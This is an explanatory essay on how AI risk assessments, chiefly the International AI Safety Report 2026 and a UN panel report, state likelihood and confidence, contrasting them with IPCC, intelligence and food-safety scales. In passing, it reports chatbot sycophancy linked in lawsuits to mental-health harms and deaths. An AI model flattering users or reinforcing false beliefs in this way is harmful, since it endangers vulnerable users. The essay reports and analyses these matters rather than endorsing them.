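# Stating confidence consistently across the chapters of an AI risk assessment

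## What an AI risk assessment contains and what "confidence" means in it

An AI risk assessment is a document in which a group of authors gathers evidence on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what harm they cause or might cause, and how people can prevent it. In large assessments, computer scientists write about test scores, economists about jobs and lawyers about regulation, and a summary at the front puts their findings side by side for readers who often read nothing else. Some of these findings are much better founded than others. They may rest on a count that anyone can repeat, on a few laboratory studies, or on what specialists expect of the year 2030. Assessments usually use the word "confidence" to describe how well founded a finding is, and this helps readers only if the word means the same thing in the chapter on jobs as in the chapter on cyberattacks.

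### The documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026. It is the second in a series that governments began after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, with two lead writers and three chapter leads. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. The report is intended for policymakers but recommends no policies.

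Their first chapter, on capabilities, describes how developers build general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots), what it can do now and what it might do by 2030. The second covers risks from malicious use (such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), risks from malfunctions (including the loss of human control over AI systems), and effects on jobs and people's autonomy. The third covers risk management, with sections on testing, technical safeguards, openly released models and the resilience of society.

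The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' page on its founding. The panel's forty experts come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and wrote the report within three months of their first meeting. They wrote it for the member states, and a United Nations press release (2026) announced that governments would hear the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel covers more than Bengio and colleagues do, including benefits and culture, but its mandate excludes military uses. The report groups its findings into seven domains.

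| Domain | Main finding, in short |
|---|---|
| Science, advances and trajectories | Systems are moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting on their own; methods for testing them lag behind |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built systems bring measurable gains where infrastructure and trained people are in place |
| Economy | Productivity gains need investment in skills, data and organisation; who will receive them is an open question |
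| Security, systems and environment | AI can assist attacks and become their target; development outpaces the capacity to reduce the risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | The design of whole systems matters more than any single output |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | The use of chatbots as companions and for mental-health advice is far ahead of the safety evidence |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist; few come with a measure of their real-world effect |

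Companies that build AI systems publish their own assessments. A system card accompanies a new model and lists the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. In a risk report, the developer explains how much danger it thinks its models pose and why it considers that danger acceptable. Customers, regulators and outside researchers read both documents, and in both the developer is assessing itself. The United Nations panel points out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share.

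An AI risk assessment often centers on what the developer could not rule out. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards than before. The company's tests had produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold for knowledge about weapons, but the company could not rule out that further tests would.

### Five kinds of claim

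Most statements in an AI risk assessment are measurements, causal findings, forecasts, claims that something is absent, or claims that a measure works. Each type needs different evidence, so a single remark about "the evidence" in a chapter rarely fits them all.

A measurement is a count or a score. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software" (a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit). In the section on cyberattacks, they write that the agent found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had introduced, plus some unintended ones. The second wording must be closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so nobody can calculate a percentage of them. The number deserves the same trust in both places, but the claim in the summary is broader.

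The United Nations panel writes that "post-training alone can increase model persuasiveness by up to 51%" and that "prompting can add a further 27%." Post-training is the extra training a developer gives a model after its initial training on its main body of data, and prompting is the wording of the instructions. These are causal findings, meaning they claim that one thing changed another. A causal claim needs a comparison, because otherwise something else might have caused the change. The panel describes a randomised experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students in mathematics lessons. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a tutoring system built around guided hints, and some used no AI. In practice sessions, the chatbot users did 48% better than the students without AI, and the tutoring system users did 127% better. In a later assessment, the chatbot users underperformed.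 Both results are causal, but high confidence in the practice result would have been no reason to expect the later one.

Forecasts are harder to check. Bengio and colleagues write that "general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks," especially in knowledge work. The sentence has no date and no definition of "likely", so it is difficult to see what would prove it wrong. They also cite a forecast with a date and a number, from a Forecasting Research Institute study. Experts in the study gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Five months after Bengio and colleagues published this, the United Nations panel put the best score at 88%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same selection of problems, but the forecast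 was specific enough for a later result to overtake it.

Claims of absence look like measurements but are often weaker. Bengio and colleagues write, "Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment," then note signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations. Researchers looked for an effect in employment data and found none, which is real evidence. Bengio and colleagues also write, from sources published before December 2025, that no one had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish. That claim depends on what victims and security firms notice and choose to publish, and a single report would make it out of date.

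The last kind of claim is that a measure works. Bengio and colleagues write, for example, that AI systems "can be made more robust by layering multiple safeguards". Such a claim requires both a causal finding and an effect large enough to matter. In a study they cite, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised viewers' accuracy at spotting them from 10.7% to 21.6%. The labels worked in the sense that accuracy doubled, but viewers still missed almost four in five of the fakes.

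A few statements fit none of these descriptions. For example, the United Nations panel is advising governments when it calls a move "from content moderation to system architecture" the most urgent shift in governance. Only the findings behind that advice can be assigned a probability.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a stated event or outcome occurs. Authors can give it as a number, a range or a word they define. Confidence is how well founded a finding is. Authors judge it from evidence and agreement. Evidence covers the type, amount, quality and consistency of the studies and data behind the finding. Agreement is how far independent studies and experts reach the same finding.

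Suppose one tester tries ten attacks on a chatbot and its safeguards stop nine, while another tries a thousand and the safeguards stop 900. Both testers would estimate the chance of stopping the next similar attack at about 90%. But a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 60% to 98% after ten attempts, and from 88% to 92% after a thousand. The estimated likelihood is the same, but the second estimate is much better supported. The number of trials is only one part of the evidence, though. If the developer had already seen the list that all thousand attacks came from, the narrow interval would be a poor guide to how often the safeguards would stop new kinds of attack.

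Bengio and colleagues' section on cyberattacks contains a real example of high likelihood with low confidence. In a table of threats, they judge it "very likely" that AI systems contributed to the rise in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and deepfakes, because the task is clearly within the systems' abilities and several sources report attackers using AI. But they later write that the table's sources "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend may have other causes. For example, the source for a 32% increase in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 says only that the increase "may reflect" attackers' use of AI.

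These statements are compatible. "Contributed" is a modest claim that would be true if AI had only helped a few gangs write better emails, so a high probability seems reasonable. But the evidence is mostly incident reports and threat intelligence, with no comparison that would separate the effect of AI from other causes. It is still unclear how much of the rise AI explains, and a reader who sees only "very likely" will not know that.

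Judging agreement between sources also takes care. The United Nations panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of young American workers in exposed occupations, alongside Danish data showing effects close to zero. The panel takes the difference as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, in which case both findings can stand. Reading it as a dispute between studies would lower confidence in both. Agreement between the two international reports is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be, because the reports are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the panel behind the other, two more members of the panel served as senior advisers to Bengio's team, and the panel cites that team's report repeatedly.

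Calibration is different because it describes the people who make the estimates. It is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated group gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. We can't tell from the FrontierMath forecast alone whether those experts were well calibrated, since an event with a 50% chance should happen half the time. A long run of such forecasts, nearly all of them too low, would show that they were not.

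In everyday speech, "confident" also describes a tone of voice. The panel uses it this way when it warns users not to take a chatbot's "linguistic confidence" as a sign that its answer is correct. Assessment writers can also use a confident tone, but it doesn't affect how well founded their findings are.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of authors publish findings even when confidence in them is low because of what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The United Nations panel is more concerned about waiting, because by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to use it.

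The premise about speed has some support. By the panel's figures, the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% little more than a year later. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to biological weapons had small samples and quickly went out of date as the systems improved. The premise about the harm of waiting applies less evenly. A government that misjudges the effect on office jobs can often correct its policy later, whereas nobody can recall an engineered pathogen. The dilemma is therefore more serious in some chapters than in others, and it does not justify early action on every risk.

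Weakly supported findings belong in an AI risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because the dilemma "is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". If they included only what they were sure of, they could say little about those risks. Readers therefore need a way to tell firm findings from tentative ones.

### Whether the reports define a scale

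The obvious way to state confidence consistently is to use a scale that defines terms such as "likely" and "high confidence", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The report by the United Nations panel on AI has no such scale, and it doesn't tie words to probabilities or grade its findings anywhere from the executive summary to the closing list of gaps. Bengio and colleagues explain their scope, process and sources at the front of their report, but they don't define their probability terms there, in the chapter on capabilities or in the sections on malicious use.

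Instead, Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence in sentences. They say that harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity now have robust empirical support, while claims about future capabilities rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also discuss evidence gaps in the individual sections. This is useful, but it grades whole subjects, and readers must still judge the strength of a particular finding from words such as "likely" and "plausible". For 2030, they present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible. Only one of the four can come true, so "plausible" can mean little more than that they would not dismiss any of them.

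The United Nations panel makes only one distinction in confidence. It names seven areas, including labour markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments, where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". Everything else therefore looks firmer, although the panel offers the seven only as examples. Its members also affirm a broad consensus on the report as a whole, without having to endorse every point. A government reading the report cannot tell which findings all forty experts accept and which some doubted.

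The panel plans thematic briefs on pressing subjects, such as the environment and child safety, and the United Nations has announced the panel's first comprehensive report for 2027. The briefs or the report could introduce a confidence scale.

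## Why chapters state different levels of confidence

The two international reports on AI have no confidence scale, so each chapter's writers choose their own words for how sure they are. When the chapter on jobs is worded less confidently than the chapter on health, the evidence on jobs may be weaker, or its writers may just be more cautious. Readers who can't tell which explanation is right learn little from the difference.

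### Warranted and unwarranted differences

A difference in stated confidence is warranted when it follows from a difference in evidence or agreement. For example, the United Nations panel finds the clearest productivity gains from AI in well-defined writing, coding and consulting tasks, where researchers have run experiments. It also writes that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether such gains will add up across a whole economy. Economists cannot randomly assign AI to some economies and withhold it from others, so they rely on models whose results depend on assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold. If an editor made the findings on tasks and on economies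 sound equally firm, readers would not learn that the evidence for them differs.

A difference in confidence is unwarranted when chapters describe the same or equally good evidence in words of different strength. One way to check is to imagine that the chapter teams had swapped studies. If the health team would have written "high confidence" where the jobs team wrote "some evidence suggests", the difference comes from the teams. The same check also reveals the opposite fault, in which teams describe stronger and weaker findings with equal confidence.

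### Three working groups and three scales

Researchers learn how to express doubt from their own discipline, and climate science provides the clearest record of how this affects a large assessment. Three working groups wrote separate volumes of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007. IPCC guidance from 2005 gave them three ways to describe uncertainty: a likelihood scale, which tied words to probabilities; a confidence scale, which gave the chance that a finding was correct; and a rating of the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, which gave no probability. The guidance let the working groups choose among these methods, and they chose differently.

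| Working group | Subject | Main way of stating uncertainty | A finding from its summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Physical science | Likelihood: "very likely" means a probability above 90% | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is very likely due to the rise in greenhouse gases from human activity |
| II | Impacts and adaptation | Confidence, sometimes with likelihood: "medium confidence" means about 5 chances in 10 of being correct | About 20–30% of the species assessed are likely to be at increased risk of extinction if warming exceeds 1.5–2.5°C (medium confidence) |
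| III | Mitigation, meaning ways to limit emissions | Evidence and agreement, without probabilities | Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 70% between 1970 and 2004 (high agreement, much evidence) |

A government official could not rank these findings by how well founded they were. "High agreement, much evidence" can't be ranked against "very likely", because only "very likely" stands for a probability. The sentence on species is difficult even on its own, and few readers can have understood it correctly. "Likely" meant a probability above 66%, so the sentence meant that there was about an even chance that the species had at least a two-in-three chance of being at increased risk.

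In its summary, Working Group III defended its choice on the grounds that the disciplines differed too much for a common approach, and that neither likelihood nor confidence could deal with uncertainties that depend on human choices. The second reason has some merit, because future emissions depend partly on what governments decide, and it is odd to tell a government the probability of its own decision.

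But the growth in emissions between 1970 and 2004 had already happened, and measuring it depends no more on human choice than measuring temperature does. Working Group III also gave the label "high agreement, much evidence" to a forecast that emissions would keep growing for the next few decades under current policies. Because the forecast explicitly assumed those policies, the group could have stated a probability based on that assumption. The group's argument justified leaving some findings without a probability, but the group applied it to all of them.

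Even when chapters used the same term, they did not always use it in the same way. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and found that authors had reported high confidence in some statements that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to refute easily. The IPCC adopted a common scale for all three working groups in its next assessment.

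The evidence for human-caused warming may well have been stronger than the evidence on extinctions, which would justify some of the difference in confidence between the volumes. But nobody could tell how much of it was justified, because three different scales were in use.

### How the same evidence comes to sound different

The United Nations panel on AI had no competing scales, but its findings differ in how specifically they describe the future. The findings on the economy give many ranges and include a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters. The median answer puts AI's contribution to American total factor productivity at roughly 1.2% a year by 2030. The findings on AI science list possible trajectories. The long-term ones include self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology", with no range, date or probability.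 The takeaway above that list omits the word "possible" and states that the field is advancing towards systems that improve themselves. The findings on democracy call concentrated power and the erosion of truth "foundational threats", without naming an outcome that anyone could later check.

Part of this difference is warranted, because economists have models that produce numbers. But economists are also the ones who show how far they disagree, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that they know the least about the future of AI.

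Undefined words are another cause. The panel describes the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in at least three ways. The summary says it circulates "more frequently", the section on human rights says it has "proliferated rapidly", and the section on child safety says it is "increasing exponentially". Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor in each period. The panel's figure, more than 8,000 images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025, covers a single year, so it cannot show a rate of growth. The writers may all have meant "a lot, and rising", but in a document for governments these are three different claims about how soon the problem will double.

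Authors can also change a claim by leaving an assumption unstated. In its section on the concentration of AI development, the panel writes that the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest *known* AI computing clusters in 2025. The summary describes the 500 as the world's top AI supercomputers, and a caption on company spending gives the figure as close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity. The last version follows from the first only if the known clusters are representative of the unknown ones, and the big ones of the small ones. Both assumptions may be roughly right, but a country with many small data centres, or with large secret ones, would have a bigger share of the world's capacity than of the list.

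Readers tend to take a claim as certain when it carries no mark of confidence. Among its findings on health, the panel writes that AI designed for specific tasks is delivering early disease screening, and cites a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography in *The Lancet*. It also writes that an AI assistant in a national health application "has demonstrated" 93% accuracy at first-line patient triage (deciding how urgently people need care), against 85% for a comparable foreign system. For this it cites an article in the magazine *Scientific Computing World*. The panel states both claims without qualification, under a takeaway about "evidence-backed gains". The assistant may be as accurate as the panel writes, but a reader who doesn't look up the references has no reason to trust that figure less than the screening claim.

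Finally, authors drop hedges and limits when they summarise. The panel writes in its findings on the economy that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, this becomes "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The summary replaces "roughly" with "over", changes the starting year and omits the country. Omitting the country matters most, because the summary is for governments worldwide, many of them in countries with labour markets quite unlike the American one.

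### A tenfold gain in data

The summary of the United Nations report makes a more serious change. In it, the panel writes that agentic AI systems (systems that plan and act towards a goal) in self-driving chemistry labs have shown "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery". In two later sections, the panel describes the gain as a more than tenfold increase in *data throughput*, citing the same 2025 paper by researchers at North Carolina State University both times.

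A self-driving lab is a robotic platform in which a machine-learning algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a press release that reprints the paper's abstract, describes a way for these labs to collect data faster. Earlier labs sent chemicals through a narrow channel, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish and then measured the product. The researchers instead varied the mixture continuously and took a measurement every half second, which gave them 20 data points from ten seconds of reaction time, where the old method gave one. Over the same period, their lab generated at least ten times more data than labs using the old method.

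Ten times more data may not make discovery ten times faster, because measurements half a second apart may give the algorithm much the same information, and people still have to find out whether a promising material works in a product. The researchers report saving time and chemicals, and their system identified the best candidates on its first attempt after training, but they don't quantify the time saved in the abstract. They tested the method on one material, tiny semiconductor crystals called cadmium selenide quantum dots.

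The researchers also compared their lab with other self-driving labs. All of the labs used machine learning, so the extra data came from the new way of running the chemistry. The panel's summary credits AI agents with the gain, but the experiment was not designed to test whether they caused it.

The change could easily happen because NC State opens its press release with ten times more data "at record speed", and someone condensing the finding might well keep the speed and drop the data. The two claims don't contradict each other, since a lab could gain tenfold in both. But this lost hedge is unusually damaging because the missing word names what the researchers measured, so writing "may have demonstrated" would not repair the sentence.

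The next sentence in the summary has the opposite fault, because it is more cautious than the body of the report. In the summary, the panel writes that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced" workloads by roughly 60% in some settings, while in the body it writes that AI assistance "can cut" them by that much. So the panel was not consistently exaggerating. It had no fixed way of carrying findings from the body into the summary, and an editor who checked each summary sentence against its source would have noticed both changes.

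### What "documented" covers

The United Nations panel describes deaths connected with chatbots in several places. Its summary states that sycophantic behaviour (reinforcing users' beliefs, true or not) "has been linked to" severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths", without naming who made the link. Its main takeaway on child safety refers to documented cases of serious harm, including death. Readers learn only from the details below that takeaway that court cases *allege* that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts led to deaths. A separate box on fatalities also begins with allegations from lawsuits, then describes the death of a 14-year-old boy based on his mother's testimony to the United States Congress.

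Deaths have official records and chatbot conversations can have transcripts, so "documented" fits them better than it fits the claim that a chatbot contributed to a death, which is the question in the lawsuits. The mother's testimony and the families' legal claims are evidence about that and deserve to be taken seriously, but they come from one side of a dispute. To judge the cause of a single death, investigators would have to consider everything else that was happening in the person's life. Estimating how often chatbots contribute to such deaths would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

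The panel has also lost a hedge here. "Linked to" leaves some room for doubt about the cause, but the takeaway calls these cases of harm from a chatbot, which means that the chatbot contributed. Someone who reads only the takeaway will think that a court or a research team has settled the question. "Families allege in court that chatbots contributed to deaths" would have been just as short. A government could still act on that sentence, since it doesn't need proof in an individual case to require safer responses to suicidal users.

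The same word is a bigger problem in the findings on elections. In its section on shared reality, the panel writes that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates. In a later box on elections, it describes several incidents, including automated phone calls in which a cloned voice of a head of state urged people not to vote in a primary, and adds that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while others dispute this.

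The box reports a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over one year, which shows that people make such fakes. It also reports an experiment in which a chatbot tuned for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, which shows what a conversation with a chatbot can do in a laboratory. But the box contains no measurement of how far a deepfake changed an election result, so it doesn't show that a fake video or recording heavily influenced a real election. The panel comes close to contradicting itself, because it presents this claim as established in one section and calls it contested in another.

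### What two labour studies can show

The United Nations panel's statements about jobs are easier to defend, though they seem inconsistent at first. In its section on uneven outcomes, the panel draws a lesson about institutions from the contrast between the American and Danish employment studies, but in its closing list of evidence gaps, it writes that no clear conclusion can be drawn from current research about the shape of labour-market effects.

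The statements are compatible when read strictly. The panel claims only that AI *can* have different effects in different places, and two places are enough to show that. A conclusion about the overall shape of the effects would require far more evidence, so the panel can reasonably be less confident about it. A doctor can similarly know that a drug works better in some patients than in others without knowing its average effect.

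The panel's lesson about institutions depends on an unstated assumption that the two studies measured the same thing. The panel describes the American figure as a *relative* decline among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It describes the Danish effects as effects on employment, hours or wages, without mentioning an age group, and elsewhere calls them "macroeconomic". Losses among the youngest workers in some occupations could be too small to show in figures for a whole workforce. If so, both results could occur in a single country, and the contrast would not be evidence about institutions. Even if the measures match, the United States and Denmark differ in much besides their institutions, perhaps including how quickly their firms adopted AI.

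In its findings on the economy, the panel introduces the same two studies as "early evidence on *productivity* impacts" (emphasis added), although falling employment is not a measure of productivity. The panel therefore uses the studies to support a lesson about institutions in one section and a statement about productivity in another, then calls for caution about the labour market as a whole in its closing list. The different level of confidence in the closing list is defensible. However, the lesson about institutions is stronger than a comparison of two countries can support, and "may reflect different institutions" would have fit better than "is evidence that".

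### How far one general caveat helps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) includes a general statement in its introduction that the evidence base is uneven, and names the broad subjects with the firmest support. This is useful to someone who reads the whole report, because it warns them not to take a tentative chapter as a sign that the risk is small. Evidence can be thin just because the danger is new.

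A general statement about confidence in the introduction helps someone who reads only one chapter much less than someone who reads the whole report. An official in a labour ministry may go straight to the section on labour markets and never see the introduction. Even if she reads it, she still has to work out which sentences in her own section to rely on, because an analysis of employment data and a forecast of automation don't deserve the same trust, even though both are about jobs.

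A general caveat would not have helped with the sentences from the United Nations report either. A reader who knew the evidence was uneven would still have believed that AI agents made materials discovery ten times faster, because nothing in that sentence indicates that its evidence is weak.

Caveats work better next to the finding they limit. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write in one sentence that harms from the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity is still limited. The United Nations panel likewise warns in its findings on the economy that most of the evidence comes from advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and that policy built on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The official from the labour ministry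 would see that warning even if she read only that page.

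## Scales for stating likelihood and confidence

A caveat next to a finding is more useful if its words have fixed meanings. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food-safety experts have written scales that define these words, and people writing an AI risk assessment could adopt one instead of inventing their own. But "likely" covers different probabilities on different scales, and experts disagree on whether writers need a second scale for the strength of the evidence.

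### The IPCC's guidance note of 2010

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the common scale that all three working groups adopted after the InterAcademy Council's review. An author team takes up to three steps for each key finding.

A chapter team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement across the field as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research reach the same conclusion. The team can't call agreement high just because its own members agree. Consistent results don't guarantee agreement either, since five weak studies can all find the same thing and still leave most experts unconvinced.

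Next, the team combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues drew a grid of the nine possible combinations, with shading that darkens towards robust evidence and high agreement, but they set no formula, so teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team states a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of these is true, the team does so when possible. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only the two ratings.

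These rules leave out three of the nine squares, including medium evidence with medium agreement. Two careful teams could therefore report the same combination differently, one stating "medium confidence" and the other giving only the two ratings. This matters for AI, where many findings probably belong in the middle of the grid.

Teams should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain why they include them. An AI assessment would often need this exception, for example when discussing the loss of human control over AI systems.

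The third step is to add a likelihood, but only if the evidence supports a probability. The probability can come from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

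Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 99.5% is likely, very likely and virtually certain. A reader who sees "likely" learns only that the probability is at least about two in three. This helps a team that can't narrow its estimate further than 70–95%, because "likely" covers the whole range. But the reader can't distinguish that team from one that is sure the probability is 70%. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, when authors know enough to give one. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". A team with no idea whether something will happen should report that the evidence is weak.

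What a team reports depends on how precisely it knows a quantity. If the quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood, the team reports only evidence and agreement. If it knows only the direction of an effect or its rough order of magnitude, it states confidence where it can. If it can give a range, it adds the likelihood of that range when possible. It states likelihood by default only when it can determine a probability or a full probability distribution. Its confidence should then be high or very high, and it doesn't need to print the confidence level.

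In an IPCC report, "very likely" on its own normally implies at least high confidence. Bengio and colleagues' judgement that AI "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing would not meet that standard, because they write that their sources rarely allow confident attribution. An IPCC team would have had to state a lower level of confidence or omit the likelihood.

A team can also state a finding without a qualifier when the evidence is overwhelming. The IPCC's Working Group I did this in 2007, when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". An unqualified finding is therefore the strongest kind of claim, but readers can rely on this only if authors qualify every key finding that has weaker evidence.

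Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage teams to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great damage. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had left out the rapid flow of ice sheets into the sea, although its authors noted the omission. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the IPCC, explains that such outcomes matter because a levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the top. AI assessments have the same problem with catastrophic risks, because authors who report only what they can state with high confidence will tend to leave out the outcomes that governments most need to prepare for.

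### From 2000 to the Seventh Assessment

The climate researchers Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. They defined confidence as a probability, with "high confidence" meaning a 67–95% chance that a finding was correct. Working Groups I and II adopted the guidance, but each chapter team adapted it to its own literature. These adaptations made sense to the researchers but, as *Uncertainty* points out, did little to help readers.

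The 2005 guidance still defined confidence numerically, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. After the working groups used different methods in the 2007 report, the InterAcademy Council recommended that all three rate evidence and agreement, as Working Group III had done. Mastrandrea and colleagues based confidence on those ratings and removed the numbers, writing that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Authors could then no longer give the probability of a probability, as a sentence on species extinctions had done in 2007. The change also removed the only definition of how the confidence and likelihood scales were related.

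The IPCC used the 2010 note again for its Sixth Assessment Report, and the note was still in use early in the Seventh Assessment cycle. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops, cites it as the basis for the IPCC's confidence statements. The workshop on methods of assessment was to recommend, among other things, how systematic reviews (which search for and appraise studies by a fixed procedure) could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. In the briefing, members of the workshops' steering committee suggest more detailed supplementary guidance for particular lines of evidence, drawing partly on GRADE, a medical framework for rating evidence. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing.

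In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose that authors derive their confidence statements from systematic reviews where these exist and follow interim steps where they don't. This would mainly improve the first step, rating the evidence, because two teams that start from the same review are less likely to rate the evidence differently.

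The IPCC (2026) expects the results of both workshops to guide its next assessment, but they are not binding. The other workshop dealt with Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, and the IPCC (2026) stresses in its report that the recommendations are not decisions and depend on authors, technical staff, the elected leadership and governments to take them up. Drafting has already begun. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) reports that governments could not agree on a timeline for the whole assessment but let the working groups continue their meetings in 2026. A supplement to the 2010 note therefore seems more likely than a new scale.

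The steering committee members also concluded that AI can't assign levels of confidence or likelihood, because this takes human judgement about the quality of evidence and because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

### Scales from intelligence and food safety

American intelligence agencies follow *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standards for analysts. The 2015 edition contains seven ranges of probability. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for the government's analysts, issues a "probability yardstick" that also has seven ranges. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, uses nine ranges. Its Scientific Committee adapted these from the IPCC's for *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*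 (2018).

| US intelligence | UK yardstick | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain: 99–100% |
| | | Extremely likely: 95–99% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–95% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–90% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–33% |
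| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–10% |
| | | Extremely unlikely: 1–5% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Almost impossible: 0–1% |

American analysts state their confidence separately from likelihood. They base their confidence on the reasoning and sources behind a judgement and on how well they understand the subject. Under the directive, they must not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. An analyst who thinks an attack very likely but has poor sources writes one sentence about the likelihood of the attack and another about the sources.

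Stating confidence in a separate sentence after the finding leaves room for a reason, which a bare "(low confidence)" does not. But someone shortening the text can delete that sentence, and the finding will still read as complete. A label in brackets after the finding, as in IPCC reports, is more likely to be kept.

The UK yardstick covers only likelihood. British analysts rate confidence on a separate scale, as low, moderate or high, and the yardstick has no rule on whether a likelihood term and a confidence rating can appear in the same sentence. It leaves gaps of five percentage points between neighbouring terms. The gaps keep the terms distinct, but an analyst who thinks something has a 78% chance of happening must round down to "likely" or up to "highly likely".

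Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the yardstick in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), which judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, whereas Bengio and colleagues' "likely" isn't tied to a defined probability range.

EFSA has no separate scale for confidence. Its experts account for as many of their doubts as they can in the probability itself. If a study has flaws, for example, they widen or shift the range. They describe in words any doubt they can't quantify, and state what they have assumed about it. They can use one of the nine ranges or give their own, such as 60–90%. If they can't give any probability, they report that the question is inconclusive.

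EFSA also expects a question to be well defined, so that a measurement or study could in principle settle it. This requirement may be the most useful part of the guidance for writers on AI. The claim "AI threatens democracy" would fail it, and the writers would have to decide which elections, which effect and which period they meant before they argued about probabilities.

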